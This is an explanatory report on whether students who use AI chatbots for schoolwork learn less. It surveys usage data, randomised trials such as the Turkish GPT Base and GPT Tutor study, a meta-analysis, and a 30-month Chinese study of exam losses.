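# Students who let AI do their learning, and the power this gives a few AI firms

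## What does it mean to outsource learning to AI, and how many students do it?

Large language models are computer programs, trained on very large amounts of text, that answer questions typed in ordinary language. OpenAI released one to the public in November 2022 as the chatbot ChatGPT, and Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and others followed with their own. These chatbots write essays, solve mathematics problems and explain concepts at little or no cost. This makes them useful to students, but also makes it easy for students to hand in work they did not do. Researchers are studying whether students who use chatbots learn less. Another worry is that if many people leave school unable to work without AI, the few firms that supply it might gain unusual influence over society.

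Two students have to work out how many litres of a 40% acid solution a chemist must add to 10 litres of a 10% solution to get a 20% solution. One pastes the question into a chatbot and copies its answer (5 litres) and working. The other writes 0.4x + 1 for the litres of acid in the mixture, cannot see what to set it equal to, and asks the chatbot to explain that step without finishing the problem. The chatbot replies that the mixture now holds x + 10 litres, and that a fifth of it must be acid. The student writes 0.4x + 1 = 0.2(x + 10) and solves it to get 5, so both students earn full marks.

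Both students practised cognitive offloading, which *A new kind of cognitive tool* (Kelly and Burkell, 2025) defines as delegating tasks to an external tool to reduce mental demand. Offloading can be harmless, as when a calculator takes over a small routine part of a problem and leaves the student free to think about the rest. But a navigation app takes over nearly the whole task, and people who rely on one more tend to know their surroundings less well. Causation runs both ways here, because people with a poor sense of direction also use the apps more.

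Outsourcing learning to AI means having it do the work that an assignment was set to make the student do. Whether a use counts as outsourcing depends on what the assignment is for. An algebra student loses little by dividing 1 by 0.2 on a calculator, but a ten-year-old learning division would be skipping the lesson. Two related terms describe how students use AI, regardless of the assignment's purpose. In automation, AI produces the work, while in augmentation it explains, questions or gives feedback as the student does the work. Some school products have guardrails, which are instructions or limits that stop the tool from simply giving the answer, to push students towards augmentation. But Kelly and Burkell argue that even asking AI for ideas or explanations, which many universities allow, can take away practice in the thinking that teachers want to develop.

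The identical homework pages measure assisted performance, which is how well a student does with AI. A closed-book test a month later would measure unaided performance. Learning loss means that a student's unaided performance is lower than it would have been without AI, so a student can improve over a year and still suffer learning loss. Researchers can't observe how the same student would have done without AI, so they need a comparison group. The most reliable way to get one is a randomised trial, in which chance decides who gets the chatbot.

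### Why effort matters

Memory research suggests that the two students will differ on that later test. Recalling something, which psychologists call retrieval practice, strengthens memory of it more than looking at it again does. In a 2006 experiment by Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke, students who read a passage twice remembered a little more of it five minutes later than students who read it once and then wrote down what they could recall. But a week later, the students who had tested themselves recalled 56% of the passage and the re-readers 42%.

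The psychologist Robert Bjork coined the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that make practice slower and less successful but leave people knowing more afterwards. Examples include spacing sessions out and trying to produce an answer before seeing it. But a student who is completely stuck on the acid problem and gives up learns little, and a well-placed hint may help more than another half hour of staring at it. By this theory, AI should harm learning when it does the retrieval and reasoning for the student, and may help when it gets a stuck student moving again. Andreas Schleicher, the education director of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries), described the distinction as "scaffold, not a crutch", according to The Star's *School students who use AI get worse test scores, OECD warns* (2026).

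Students could always copy from friends, but a finished assignment was still a usable sign of learning because producing correct work normally took most of the thinking the teacher wanted. Chatbots weaken the link between correct work and thinking. In one trial of mathematics practice, unrestricted access to a chatbot raised students' scores while they used it and lowered their scores when they worked without it.

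Studies of AI and learning usually report effects in standard deviations (SDs), a measure of how spread out scores are in a group. Suppose a test has an average of 70 and an SD of 10, with about two thirds of students scoring between 60 and 80. An effect of −0.2 SD would lower the average student's score from 70 to 68, which is a fall from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 42nd. On a test with an SD of 100, the same effect would be 20 points, so the unit lets researchers compare tests with different scales. But the size of an effect in SDs also depends on how much students' scores vary. At a selective college where scores are close together and the SD is only 5, the same two-point drop would be 0.4 SD.

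### How many students use AI, and what they ask of it

The widest survey comes from PISA, the OECD's international test of 15-year-olds, which tested more than 760,000 students in 91 countries and economies in its 2025 round (Cormann, 2026, *International launch of PISA 2025*). The OECD's *Student school life and beyond* shows that, on average across OECD countries, 14% of students reported never or almost never using AI for schoolwork, and about one in five reported using it almost daily. The OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* shows that 46% use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn.

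Students' use of AI for schoolwork varies widely between countries, and the differences don't simply follow wealth or test scores. Japan and Estonia both score well and use AI relatively little, while Korea and Singapore, which also score well, have pushed digital learning through large national policies. 0dev's *OECD report shows students using AI daily underperform non-users* reports that nearly 40% of students in Japan never use AI for schoolwork, compared with 4% in Viet Nam. This anonymous summary is a weak source, though its figure for Japan fits the OECD's description.

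AI use rises with age. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), a survey of 1,204 American children, found that 12% of AI users aged 9 to 12 use it for schoolwork every day, compared with 24% of those aged 13 to 15 and 30% of those aged 16 and 17. In Japan, 36.6% of elementary, 43.2% of junior high and 73.7% of high school students used conversational AI, according to a November 2025 survey covered in The Star's *Over 70 per cent of Japan highschoolers use AI* (2026).

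Stephenson and Armstrong's *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* found that nearly all of the 1,054 British undergraduates it polled had used AI for assessed work, up from just over half two years earlier. In the United States, the recent growth has come from schools. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, found that the share of students using AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% that December (MeriTalk SLG, *AI use for homework jumps, schools urged to clarify rules*), while college use held steady (eSchool News, *Student use of AI for homework rises*, 2026).

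Two surveys of American teenagers, taken about seven months apart, found different levels of AI use. The Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) asked about "chatbots", while Common Sense Media's *Teens in the AI Era* (2026) asked about any "AI tool", which includes writing assistants such as Grammarly. The gap is probably due partly to growth in use between the surveys and partly to the difference in wording.

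| Group | When | Share using AI for schoolwork | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15-year-olds, OECD average | 2025 | 86% more than "never or almost never" | OECD |
| US, ages 13–17 | Sept–Oct 2025 | 54% (chatbots) | McClain and colleagues |
| US, ages 13–17 | Apr–May 2026 | 70% (any AI tool) | Common Sense Media |
| US, students aged 12–29 | Dec 2025 | 62% (homework) | MeriTalk SLG |
| Canada, students | 2025 | 73% | Kelly and Burkell |
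| UK, undergraduates | Dec 2025 | 94% (assessed work) | Stephenson and Armstrong |

These figures include anyone who has used AI at all. Only 10% of the teenagers in the Pew survey did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 21% did some and 23% did a little.

How students use AI matters more than whether they use it. Among the British undergraduates, 61% had used it to explain concepts and 49% to summarise an article. A quarter had generated text and edited it before putting it into assessed work, and 12% had put AI text in directly, up from 3% in 2024. Common Sense Media found that among American teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 25% had used an answer as it was, 31% had reworded one to sound like themselves, and 35% had improved one with what they knew. This means roughly one in six American teenagers overall has handed in an AI answer unchanged, though the survey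 did not measure how often.

In the same survey, 63% of users had got answers from AI in at least one of those ways, and 77% had used it for help without direct answers, such as checking finished work. Those shares add up to 140%, so at least 40% of users had done both. Many students switch between cheating and diligent learning depending on the assignment, the deadline and how much they care. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (Contractor and Reyes, 2025) also found that automation and augmentation were both common at a selective American college.

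AI companies can see what students type, which surveys don't record. In April 2025 Anthropic published an analysis of 574,740 academic conversations that people with university email addresses had with its chatbot Claude over 18 days. Of these, 39.3% involved creating or improving educational content, such as practice questions or edited essays. Peters (2025), in *Empowering Educators*, explains that Anthropic classed conversations as "direct" when the student asked for a solution or a finished text with little back and forth. By Anthropic's count, nearly half were direct. Some of those were surely innocent, since a request for a definition is also direct, but in others, according to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher-level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*, students sought answers to multiple-choice questions or asked Claude to reword text so that it would pass plagiarism checks.

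OpenAI's September 2025 paper *How People Use ChatGPT* covers all ChatGPT users, not only students. It classed about a tenth of messages as tutoring or teaching, and found that people under 26 sent nearly half of all messages from adults. It cannot distinguish a student's request for an essay from an office worker's request for a memo.

Both sets of figures come from the companies themselves, each of which sees only its own users, chooses the categories, and has an interest in how the results look. Anthropic's sample also overrepresents computer science students, who were 38.6% of users but about 5% of American students. Downes, in *Anthropic Education Report*, suspects that the sample included a fair number of teachers. The student figures predate several generations of models, and the company's follow-up, Anthropic (2025), does not update them because it looked at about 74,000 conversations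 from educators.

### Why nobody knows how many students cheat

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) notes that large ordinary surveys find little or no change since before ChatGPT in how often high school students report dishonest behaviour. Surveys designed to shield respondents find that 20% to 34% of college students have used AI to cheat.

A list experiment can estimate how many students hand in AI-written work without asking any of them to admit it. Researchers randomly split respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I missed a lecture this term", and reports only how many are true. The other group does the same with a fifth statement added, "I handed in work that a chatbot wrote". If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, the difference suggests that about 30% of the second group did so. These estimates are imprecise.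 With 1,000 respondents and an SD of about 1 in the counts, the estimate could easily be off by 12 percentage points in either direction, so a range of 20% to 34% across separate studies is not much of a disagreement.

The two kinds of survey do not flatly contradict each other either, since one tracks a trend, mostly among school pupils, and the other estimates a level among college students. Cheating overall could also stay flat if chatbots replaced copying from classmates. But there are good reasons to distrust the flat trend. People underreport what embarrasses them, and a 2025 pilot study, *Assessing the Prevalence of AI-assisted Cheating in Programming Courses*, raises the question of whether students would admit to cheating in a survey at all. Students also disagree about what counts as cheating. CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework* reports that only 45%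 in the RAND survey agreed that getting direct answers to homework was cheating, so a student who pastes in the acid problem every night may truthfully report not cheating.

Asking students what they did, as Common Sense Media did, avoids that problem, but students may still misremember or be too embarrassed to answer truthfully. School network records also miss a lot of AI use. Among teenagers who use AI for schoolwork, 44% had run into a blocked tool at school, and 59% of those had switched to a personal device. Rismanchian and colleagues instead measured behaviour, comparing the time students spent on problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot with the time they spent on problems that are not.

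Students are also poorly placed to report whether they are learning, and only a test without AI can settle the question. Two thirds of the teenagers who use AI for schoolwork told Common Sense Media that it helps them understand the material, and 39% felt they were missing out on learning. In the RAND survey, 67% thought more AI use harms critical thinking. People who re-read a passage also feel well prepared, and the Roediger and Karpicke result shows how misleading that feeling can be.

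### Learning loss and the power of providers

Public argument about students and AI tends to conflate two claims. The first is that AI causes learning loss, which researchers can check by comparing unaided performance. The second is that a generation unable to work without AI would give unusual influence to the providers, the firms that supply the models and chatbots. Test scores cannot establish the second claim, because it also requires that students stay dependent as adults and that they depend on particular firms.

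Dependence means being unable, or no longer willing, to do a task without a tool. There are early signs of it: 16% of the American children who use AI for homework told Common Sense Media that they have trouble starting or finishing when they cannot use it. But a student who cannot write an essay without a chatbot, and can move from ChatGPT to Gemini in a minute, depends on AI but hardly on OpenAI. A provider's power depends partly on the switching cost, which is what a student, school or state would lose in money, effort or data by changing provider. Learning loss could be severe even if many interchangeable suppliers compete and none can dictate anything, and a few firms could gain great influence through offices and governments even if every student learned as much as before.

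## Do students learn less when an experiment gives them a chatbot?

Students given a chatbot learned less in some trials, more in others, and in several there was no detectable difference between the groups. All the trials were randomised and ended with an unaided test. The best-known trial found a loss. It used the chatbots available in autumn 2023, so it is a starting point for the evidence.

### A mathematics trial in Turkey

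*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, grades 9 to 11, at a large Turkish high school. Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, the teacher reviewed a topic at the board, students worked through practice problems, and then they sat an exam with books and laptops closed. Every exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, and graders from outside the school marked them.

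The school fills its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Control classes used the textbook and their notes. The other classes got laptops with one of two chatbots, GPT Base or GPT Tutor, both of which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

The two versions looked the same to students and differed only in the hidden instructions that GPT-4 received. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, the 2024 working paper behind the published article, gives an example of each set of instructions. One practice problem asked for the equation of the line that passes through (−2, 3) and is parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. For GPT Base, the researchers gave GPT-4 the problem and briefly told it to tutor the student and follow the student's requests. A student who typed "What is the answer?" would normally get an answer.

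For GPT Tutor, the researchers added the teachers' solution (the lines share a slope of 2/3, which leads to 2x − 3y + 13 = 0) and a list of likely mistakes, such as reading the slope as 2. They also instructed GPT-4 never to give the full solution, to ask for the student's own work before helping, and to start with the smallest possible hint. A student who made the same request for the answer would then normally get a question about where they were stuck.

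| Practice with | Practice mark (tool available) | Exam mark (no tool) |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

These are average marks out of 100, and the figures for the two chatbot groups are adjusted for students' earlier grades. GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% and GPT Tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, GPT Base students scored 17% lower than the control classes, a difference of about 5 marks, or 0.19 SD. This estimate is fairly imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a loss of about 3% to one of about 30%.

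GPT Tutor students scored almost exactly the same as the control students on the exam. The guardrails largely removed the harm, but the students showed no measurable extra learning, even though their practice marks had more than doubled. The chatbots also narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger students during practice, but not on the exam.

### Why GPT Base did harm

GPT Tutor withheld answers and had the correct ones in its instructions, so the difference has two possible explanations. GPT Base may have misled students with wrong answers, or it may have let them skip the work. The researchers sent GPT Base the message it most often received from students, "What is the answer?", ten times for each of 57 practice problems. It answered correctly 51% of the time. In 42% of cases it used the wrong method, and in 8% it used the right method but made an arithmetic error.

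Bastani and colleagues think copying caused most of the harm to learning. When GPT Base tended to use a wrong method on a practice problem, students lost marks on that problem but did not do detectably worse on the matching exam problem. Students who read the working should also have caught arithmetic slips more easily than wrong methods, since they know arithmetic well. But both kinds of error lowered practice marks by about the same amount, as one would expect if students copied answers without following them. The chat logs also fit this explanation. The large majority of GPT Base conversations included at least one message that only pasted the question or asked for the answer, while GPT Tutor students sent more messages, and more of them tried the problem or asked for help with it.

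GPT-4's errors matter for how far the result applies to today's chatbots, which rarely get school algebra wrong. The study's statistical model includes an estimate for problems that GPT-4 never got wrong. On those, GPT Base students gained about 36 marks in practice and lost about 3.5 on the exam, compared with a loss of 5.4 overall. About two thirds of the harm might therefore remain with an error-free chatbot, though the margin of error on the smaller loss includes zero. A more accurate chatbot also gives students less reason to check its work, which could make the harm worse.

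### Why students did not notice

After each session, the researchers asked students how they thought they had done. GPT Base students did not think they had learned less or done worse on the exam. GPT Tutor students thought they had done significantly better on the exam, but they had not.

The survey doesn't show why students made this mistake, but it is easy to see how they could. GPT Base students handed in better practice answers than usual, and an exam mark of 27 out of 100 would not have seemed alarming when even the control classes averaged only 32.

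The trial's researchers acknowledge its limits. Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning by acting as a crutch*, quotes co-author Alp Sungu as saying, "We tested one tool with fairly simple prompt engineering". The trial covered one subject in one school, when chatbots were still new to students. The exam came right after practice in the same session, so it measured what students could do unaided that day, not what they remembered later.

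### A trial at an American college that found gains

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested students immediately after studying and again a week later. They ran their trial in spring 2025 with 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College, a selective liberal arts college in Vermont where more than 80% of students already used AI. Their recruitment notices mentioned only "a study on learning", so that students' views on AI would not affect who signed up.

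Each student got a technical topic that few of them knew much about: blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing. They had up to 35 minutes to learn about it and write an essay of about 500 words, starting with a short introductory text. About half were randomly assigned to a group that could use any AI tool, with ordinary ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) already open in a browser tab. The others could use the web but not AI. Everyone then answered five multiple-choice questions without help. About a week later, they returned for a ten-question test and a second essay, both unannounced and done without help.

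On the first test, which had five questions, the students with AI access got 63.5% right and the others got 56.3%, a gain of 0.28 SD, or about a third of a question. On a ten-question test a week later, the scores were 53.9% and 50.0%, a gain of 0.21 SD, or about four tenths of a question. About a third of the students who could use ChatGPT never opened it, but Contractor and Reyes kept them in the AI group because dropping them would have undone the randomisation. For the students who used AI because they had access to it, they estimate gains of 0.41 SD on the first test and 0.30 SD on the second.

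The gain a week later, 0.21 SD, is less certain. Its p-value is 0.068, which means that if access to AI made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in about 7 out of 100 such trials. Researchers usually want fewer than 5. The margin of error runs from just below zero to about 0.44 SD. With this many students, Contractor and Reyes also can't tell whether the gain really shrank over the week, because chance could easily explain the drop from 0.28 SD.

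Some students cheated on the first test, which probably explains part of the immediate gain. Proctors flagged about 3% of the students without AI access for breaking the rules, and the rate was 5.6 percentage points higher among students with access. When Contractor and Reyes asked students at the end of the experiment, 1% of those without access admitted cheating, and the rate was 9.6 points higher among those with access. They estimate that cheating accounts for 17% to 22% of the gain. The gain falls to 0.24 SD when they exclude the students proctors flagged, and to 0.15 SD, about half the original figure, when they exclude those who confessed.

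Both recalculations could be biased, because they remove students for something they did after the randomisation, so the groups no longer differ by chance alone. But no proctor saw any cheating in the second session, and no student admitted to any. Cheating could therefore explain part of the immediate gain, which is statistically stronger, but probably not the gain a week later.

The essays are harder to interpret. Graders rated the AI group's first essays 0.34 SD higher, but a detection program flagged about 22 percentage points more of that group's text as written by AI. A week later, when nobody had AI, the group's essays still scored 0.24 SD higher (p = 0.083).

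In the July 2026 version of the paper, Contractor and Reyes instead reported that essay quality changed little while students had AI, and that the unaided essays a week later were better in style and relevance to the question. In the October version, the unaided essays improved significantly in style and use of evidence, but the gain in relevance is estimated too imprecisely to be significant. The students wrote the essays more than a year before either version came out, so the change must come from the grading or the analysis. The share of the test effect that remained after a week fell from 76% to 54% between versions, but the immediate effect barely changed (it was 0.27 SD in July), so the test scores are more trustworthy than the essay results.

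Students in both groups spent about 33 of their 35 minutes on the task, so the trial shows what AI does to a fixed amount of study time. At home, a student who gets a finished essay in one minute can spend the other 34 on something else. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge this and do not claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning overall. They also found that the gains lasted longer among students who asked ChatGPT for explanations than among the few who had it write for them, though students chose how to use it.

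The Middlebury students who had used AI judged its effect better than the Turkish students had. They guessed that it had raised their score on the second test by 3.0 percentage points, close to the actual 3.9. Students who had not used AI guessed that it would have added 25.5 points.

### Trials that found losses or no difference

A later trial also found that students did better in practice and worse on the exam, as in the Turkish study. Li, Liu and Ye (2026), in *Is ChatGPT a Boon or a Bane for Learning?*, studied 583 students in 12 analytics courses, following an analysis plan they had published in advance. Some students had ChatGPT for their practice problems and others had only a search engine. The ChatGPT group scored 7.14 points higher in practice and 4.18 points lower on a paper exam with no tools. The Turkish control classes had no computers, but this comparison group could look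 things up online, so the loss is in addition to any effect a search engine has on learning.

Franco and colleagues (2026) found neither a gain nor a loss in learning from access to ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes describe the trial, in which 572 students at the University of Nottingham studied Esperanto in a supervised room. They had a 15-minute lesson and then about 20 minutes of practice questions. One group could browse the web, another could also use ChatGPT without limits, and a third had ChatGPT and a short written guide on using it to learn. On a 15-question exam taken without help, the unlimited group scored 0.04 SD above the web group and the guided group scored 0.12 SD below it. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

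Esperanto suits such a trial because almost no students know any beforehand. With about 190 students in each group, the trial can rule out a large effect in either direction, but it could easily have missed a real gain or loss of 0.1 SD. The students with AI scored about the same despite attempting fewer practice questions, so ChatGPT may have helped them learn more from each question, or the extra questions may have taught the other students little.

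Trials with programmers have also found large gains during practice that mostly disappear on the test. Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2023) taught the programming language Python to beginners aged 10 to 17 over ten sessions. Those who had OpenAI's Codex, an early code-writing model, did 1.67 SD better during training. They did no better than the others on a test without it straight afterwards. A week later they were 0.41 SD ahead at changing existing code, but this is weak evidence because the trial had only 69 children.

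Bassner and colleagues (2026) gave introductory students at the Technical University of Munich a 90-minute Java programming exercise. ChatGPT and a purpose-built AI tutor called Iris both improved students' work, but neither made a difference to their results on a supervised knowledge test. Iris guided students instead of giving them finished code, so this is a second case, after GPT Tutor, in which students using a chatbot with guardrails learned no more than those studying without AI.

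### The average of 14 trials

Contractor and Reyes also combined the results of earlier experiments. They looked for randomised trials from 2023 to 2026 with at least 50 students, in which one group had no AI and everyone took the final test without it. The 14 they found gave 24 estimates. On average, students who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. Li, Liu and Ye's trial is not among the 14, and Contractor and Reyes left out their own result.

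Several of these trials, which ran for weeks in ordinary schools, found clear gains. Google's LearnLM Team (2026) randomly assigned 48 mathematics classes in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, the AI classes used Gemini's Guided Learning feature in half their weekly lessons, which raised scores by 0.26 SD. De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied Nigerian secondary students who practised English with Microsoft's Copilot in after-school sessions run by teachers. Scores rose by 0.24 SD on a test of English skills and 0.21 SD on the school's regular exam. Dai and colleagues (2025) added AI hints and feedback to Chinese tenth-graders' physics homework for five weeks, but found only small gains that could have been due to chance.

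Fischer and colleagues (2025) had university students in Berlin read two extracts from an economics textbook. Students who had an AI tutor throughout scored 0.34 SD higher than those with only the text. Students who had to read alone for ten minutes before they could open the tutor scored only 0.13 SD higher than the text-only group, which could be chance. This counts against the idea that delaying access to AI always helps learning. In two small experiments by Lehmann and colleagues (2025), German students who practised Python with ChatGPT scored 0.25 and 0.42 SD higher than those without it, but neither difference was statistically significant.

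The largest gains come mostly from small trials with health students. Huang and colleagues (2025) taught operating skills to dental students and found a gain of 0.67 SD on a virtual-reality test. Kavadella and colleagues (2024) found a gain of 0.52 SD among dental students on a ten-question exam, and Gan and colleagues (2024) found 0.40 SD among medical students revising orthopaedics. Ba and colleagues (2024) found no difference among medical interns, most of whom scored near the top of the exam anyway. The largest gain, 0.86 SD, was in construction engineering, where Hou and colleagues (2026) gave undergraduates an AI assistant and a structured way of prompting it. Students given the same assistant without that structure gained almost nothing.

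| Trial | Students | AI group had | Comparison group had | Result without AI (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LearnLM Team | 1,423 | Gemini in half of lessons | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 |
| Bastani and colleagues | 839 | GPT Base / GPT Tutor | Textbook and notes | −0.19 / −0.01 |
| De Simone and colleagues | 759 | Copilot, with teachers | No AI | +0.24 / +0.21 (school exam) |
| Franco and colleagues | 572 | ChatGPT / ChatGPT and a guide | Web browsing | +0.04 / −0.12 |
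| Dai and colleagues | 349 | Hints and feedback on homework | No AI help | +0.03 to +0.21 |
| Fischer and colleagues | 334 | AI tutor / tutor after ten minutes | Textbook | +0.34 / +0.13 |
| Bassner and colleagues | 275 | ChatGPT / Iris | No AI | −0.01 / −0.07 |
| Huang and colleagues | 187 | ChatGPT and videos | Videos | +0.67 |
| Lehmann and colleagues | 176 | ChatGPT (two experiments) | No AI | +0.25 / +0.42 |
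| Gan and colleagues | 110 | ChatGPT | Internet resources | +0.40 |
| Hou and colleagues | 95 | AI assistant / with set prompts | Lecture slides | +0.09 / +0.86 |
| Ba and colleagues | 77 | ChatGPT-assisted teaching | Bedside teaching | −0.07 |
| Kavadella and colleagues | 70 | ChatGPT | Literature search | +0.52 |
| Kazemitabaar and colleagues | 69 | Codex | No AI | −0.05 / +0.41 (a week later) |

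Many of the 14 trials behind the 0.19 SD average tested custom tutors, or AI inside lessons that a teacher ran. These differ a lot from a chatbot that a student opens alone, so the average should not be read as the effect of giving a student ChatGPT. Contractor and Reyes also combined the results within each trial before averaging across trials, and gave more weight to the more precise ones. GPT Tutor's result was more precise than GPT Base's, so the Turkish trial, famous for GPT Base's loss of 0.19 SD, enters the average at only about −0.06 SD.

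The comparison groups also differ. None used AI, but some had a textbook, some had the internet and some had a teacher at a patient's bedside. A chatbot that compares well with lecture slides can still compare poorly with a good teacher. In Nigeria, the sessions took place after school, so part of the gain may come from the extra hours of English and the teachers who ran the sessions.

Another reason for caution is that the larger trials tended to find smaller effects. Seven trials analysed more than 200 students, and none of their estimates is above 0.34 SD. All six estimates of 0.4 SD or more come from the seven smaller trials. This pattern would be expected if small studies with disappointing results tend to stay unpublished, a common problem in education research. The simple average of the seven larger trials is roughly 0.1 SD, about half the pooled figure.

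Other reviews report much larger gains. *Can ChatGPT as a generative AI tool enhance university student academic achievement* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) puts the average effect on university students at 0.96 SD, enough to lift an average student to about the 83rd percentile. It is hard to believe that students improve this much at working alone, since none of the seven larger trials found an effect close to that size. Much of the gap is probably due to the choice of studies, because reviews tend to produce higher averages when they include studies without randomisation or tests that students take with the chatbot open.

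Contractor and Reyes cite a review of 747 trials of all kinds of educational programmes, in which the typical effect on standardised tests was 0.10 SD. Comparing the AI trials with that review makes AI look better than it should, because it is much easier to raise scores on a short test of material students studied an hour earlier than on a standardised test at the end of a school year. Most of the 14 AI trials were short, and none ran much longer than the eight-week trial in Sierra Leone. Only Kazemitabaar and colleagues tested students again a week later to see what they had retained.

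## What happens over months and years of ordinary homework?

Two studies from 2026 cover years instead of weeks, and their students chose which tools to use and how to use them. One follows secondary students in a Chinese county for 30 months, and the other uses ten years of records from an American mathematics website. Neither is a randomised trial, so both rely on other ways of making a fair comparison.

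### How the Chinese study works

Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026), in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, studied 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12, about 90% of the secondary students in a county in central China. In late June 2025, the local education bureau surveyed them about when they had first used generative AI and how many hours a week they used it. More than 96% gave valid answers. The bureau also supplied school records, including marks on monthly closed-book exams in seven to nine subjects and on weekly homework. Students collected and returned homework online, so the records include the time between opening and submitting each assignment.

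Hardly any of these students used AI in 2022, but about 80% did by June 2025. Many started in September 2024 or January 2025, when the Chinese firm DeepSeek released new models. They mostly used general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, not tutoring products.

Comparing users' marks with non-users' marks would mislead if stronger students took up AI first. Comparing each user's marks before and after would confuse the effect of AI with changes in the exams. A difference-in-differences design avoids both problems by comparing the change in users' marks with the change in non-users' marks. Suppose a student first used AI in October 2023, and that 100 is the average mark of students who are not using it. The student's mark was 100 in September 2023 and 82 the following April. Over the same months, the average mark of students who never used AI rose from 100 to 102, because the April exam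 was a little easier. The student's mark changed by −18 and the non-users' average by +2, so the estimated effect of AI is −20.

Students started using AI at different times, which economists call a "staggered" design. Strömberg and colleagues do this calculation for every starting month and every later month, then average the results for students who have used AI for the same length of time. They compare these students with the fifth of students who had not used AI by June 2025. Simpler versions of the method also compare later starters with early ones, which gives wrong answers if the early starters' marks are still falling. With the same records, a simpler version gives an average loss of 10% on monthly exams instead of 13%.

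The method assumes that, without AI, users' marks would have changed in the same way as non-users' marks. Nobody can observe that, but researchers can check whether the two groups' marks changed in the same way before the users started using AI. In the ten months beforehand, the groups' exam marks differed by about 0.2%.

### Better homework and worse exams

About six months after students started using AI, their homework marks were 18% higher than they would otherwise have been, and their average time per assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to 45. But their marks on the monthly exams were 20% lower (1.4 standard deviations).

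| Outcome | Average over all months since starting | Once the effect had fully developed |
|---|---|---|
| Homework marks | +11% | +18% (after 6–10 months) |
| Time per assignment | −12 minutes | −19 minutes (after 6–10 months) |
| Monthly exams | −13% | −20% (after 6–10 months) |
| High school entrance exam | −7% | −24% (after two years or more) |
| College entrance exam | −7% | −18% (after two years or more) |

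The loss on monthly exams was small in the first month, grew for about half a year and then levelled off, so a trial that stopped after a few weeks would have missed most of it. In the Turkish trial by Bastani and colleagues, the harm appeared within a single session. Strömberg and colleagues think it appeared sooner there because the Turkish chatbot came with the practice problems loaded, while the Chinese students had to work out how to do their homework with a general-purpose app. They also suspect that the damage accumulates, because a student who skips the practice on one topic gets less out of later lessons that build on it.

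A slow decline is also hard to notice. Strömberg and colleagues estimate that AI had lowered the county's average exam mark by only 3.4% in the two school years to June 2024. The loss reached 9.9% a year later, mainly because many more students had started using AI. Most teachers see a student's marks in one subject, where a 20% fall over six months is unusual but not alarming, since it happens in about 4% of cases among students who don't use AI. Students may not connect their falling marks with AI either, because effortless work gives a false sense of fluency, as the researchers suggest in *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026).

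In the records, marks fell by 27% on average in social sciences such as politics and geography, 22% in mathematics and science, 17% in English and 9% in Chinese. Most trials have been in mathematics, programming or foreign languages, so they may have missed the subjects where students lose most.

Students in grades 7 to 9 lost more than older students (24% against 17%). Teachers told the researchers that high school students have more supervised work and use AI less freely. The third of students with the best marks before AI lost 24%, while the weakest third lost 16%. AI therefore narrowed the gap between strong and weak students, but only because the strong ones lost more. Boys lost slightly more than girls, mostly because they used AI for more hours.

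### What happened on the entrance exams

The monthly exams test recent lessons, and the students' own teachers write and mark them. The Zhongkao, at the end of grade 9, determines which high school students attend, and the Gaokao, at the end of grade 12, determines which university they enter. Provincial panels write both exams, and two people mark each answer without knowing whose it is.

Students who used AI scored on average about 7% lower (roughly 0.45 SD) on each entrance exam, the Zhongkao and the Gaokao. This is about half the loss the same groups had on ordinary exams that month (14% in grade 9 and 11% in grade 12). Among students who had used AI for two years or more, the loss was 24% on the Zhongkao and 18% on the Gaokao. Strömberg and colleagues attribute the difference to what the exams cover, since a student who started using AI in January 2025 had learned most of the material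 for a June 2025 entrance exam without it.

The evidence from these exams is weaker than that from the monthly ones. The researchers have June 2025 entrance scores only for grades 9 and 12, so they can't check whether users and non-users were on parallel paths beforehand. They use each student's last monthly exam before starting AI as the "before" score, although it is a different kind of test. A simpler analysis that adjusts for earlier marks gives a similar average loss of about 5%. The researchers also found no gap between future users and non-users in the grade 12 students' 2022 Zhongkao results, from before the students had AI.

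The two-year figures come from a small group. To have used AI for two years by June 2025, a student had to start by June 2023, and few did because China blocks ChatGPT and Doubao did not launch until August 2023. The 7% loss is therefore a better guide to the typical user in 2025. That loss would probably grow as later starters reach two years of use, though not necessarily to 18% or 24%, because their losses on monthly exams have been smaller.

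### How many students outsourced their homework

Strömberg and colleagues could not see what students typed into their chatbots, so they used homework times to infer outsourcing to AI. Students without AI generally needed at least 50 minutes for an assignment, and those who took longer got better marks on both homework and exams. More than half of AI users took between 20 and 50 minutes and got very high homework marks, but did very badly on exams.

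The researchers counted a user as outsourcing if homework took less than 50 minutes, and as fully outsourcing if it took less than 45. By these definitions, 58% of users were outsourcing and 34% were fully outsourcing. Among students who had used AI for more than five months, the figures were 81% and 50%. Users who spent as long on homework as non-users scored about the same on exams.

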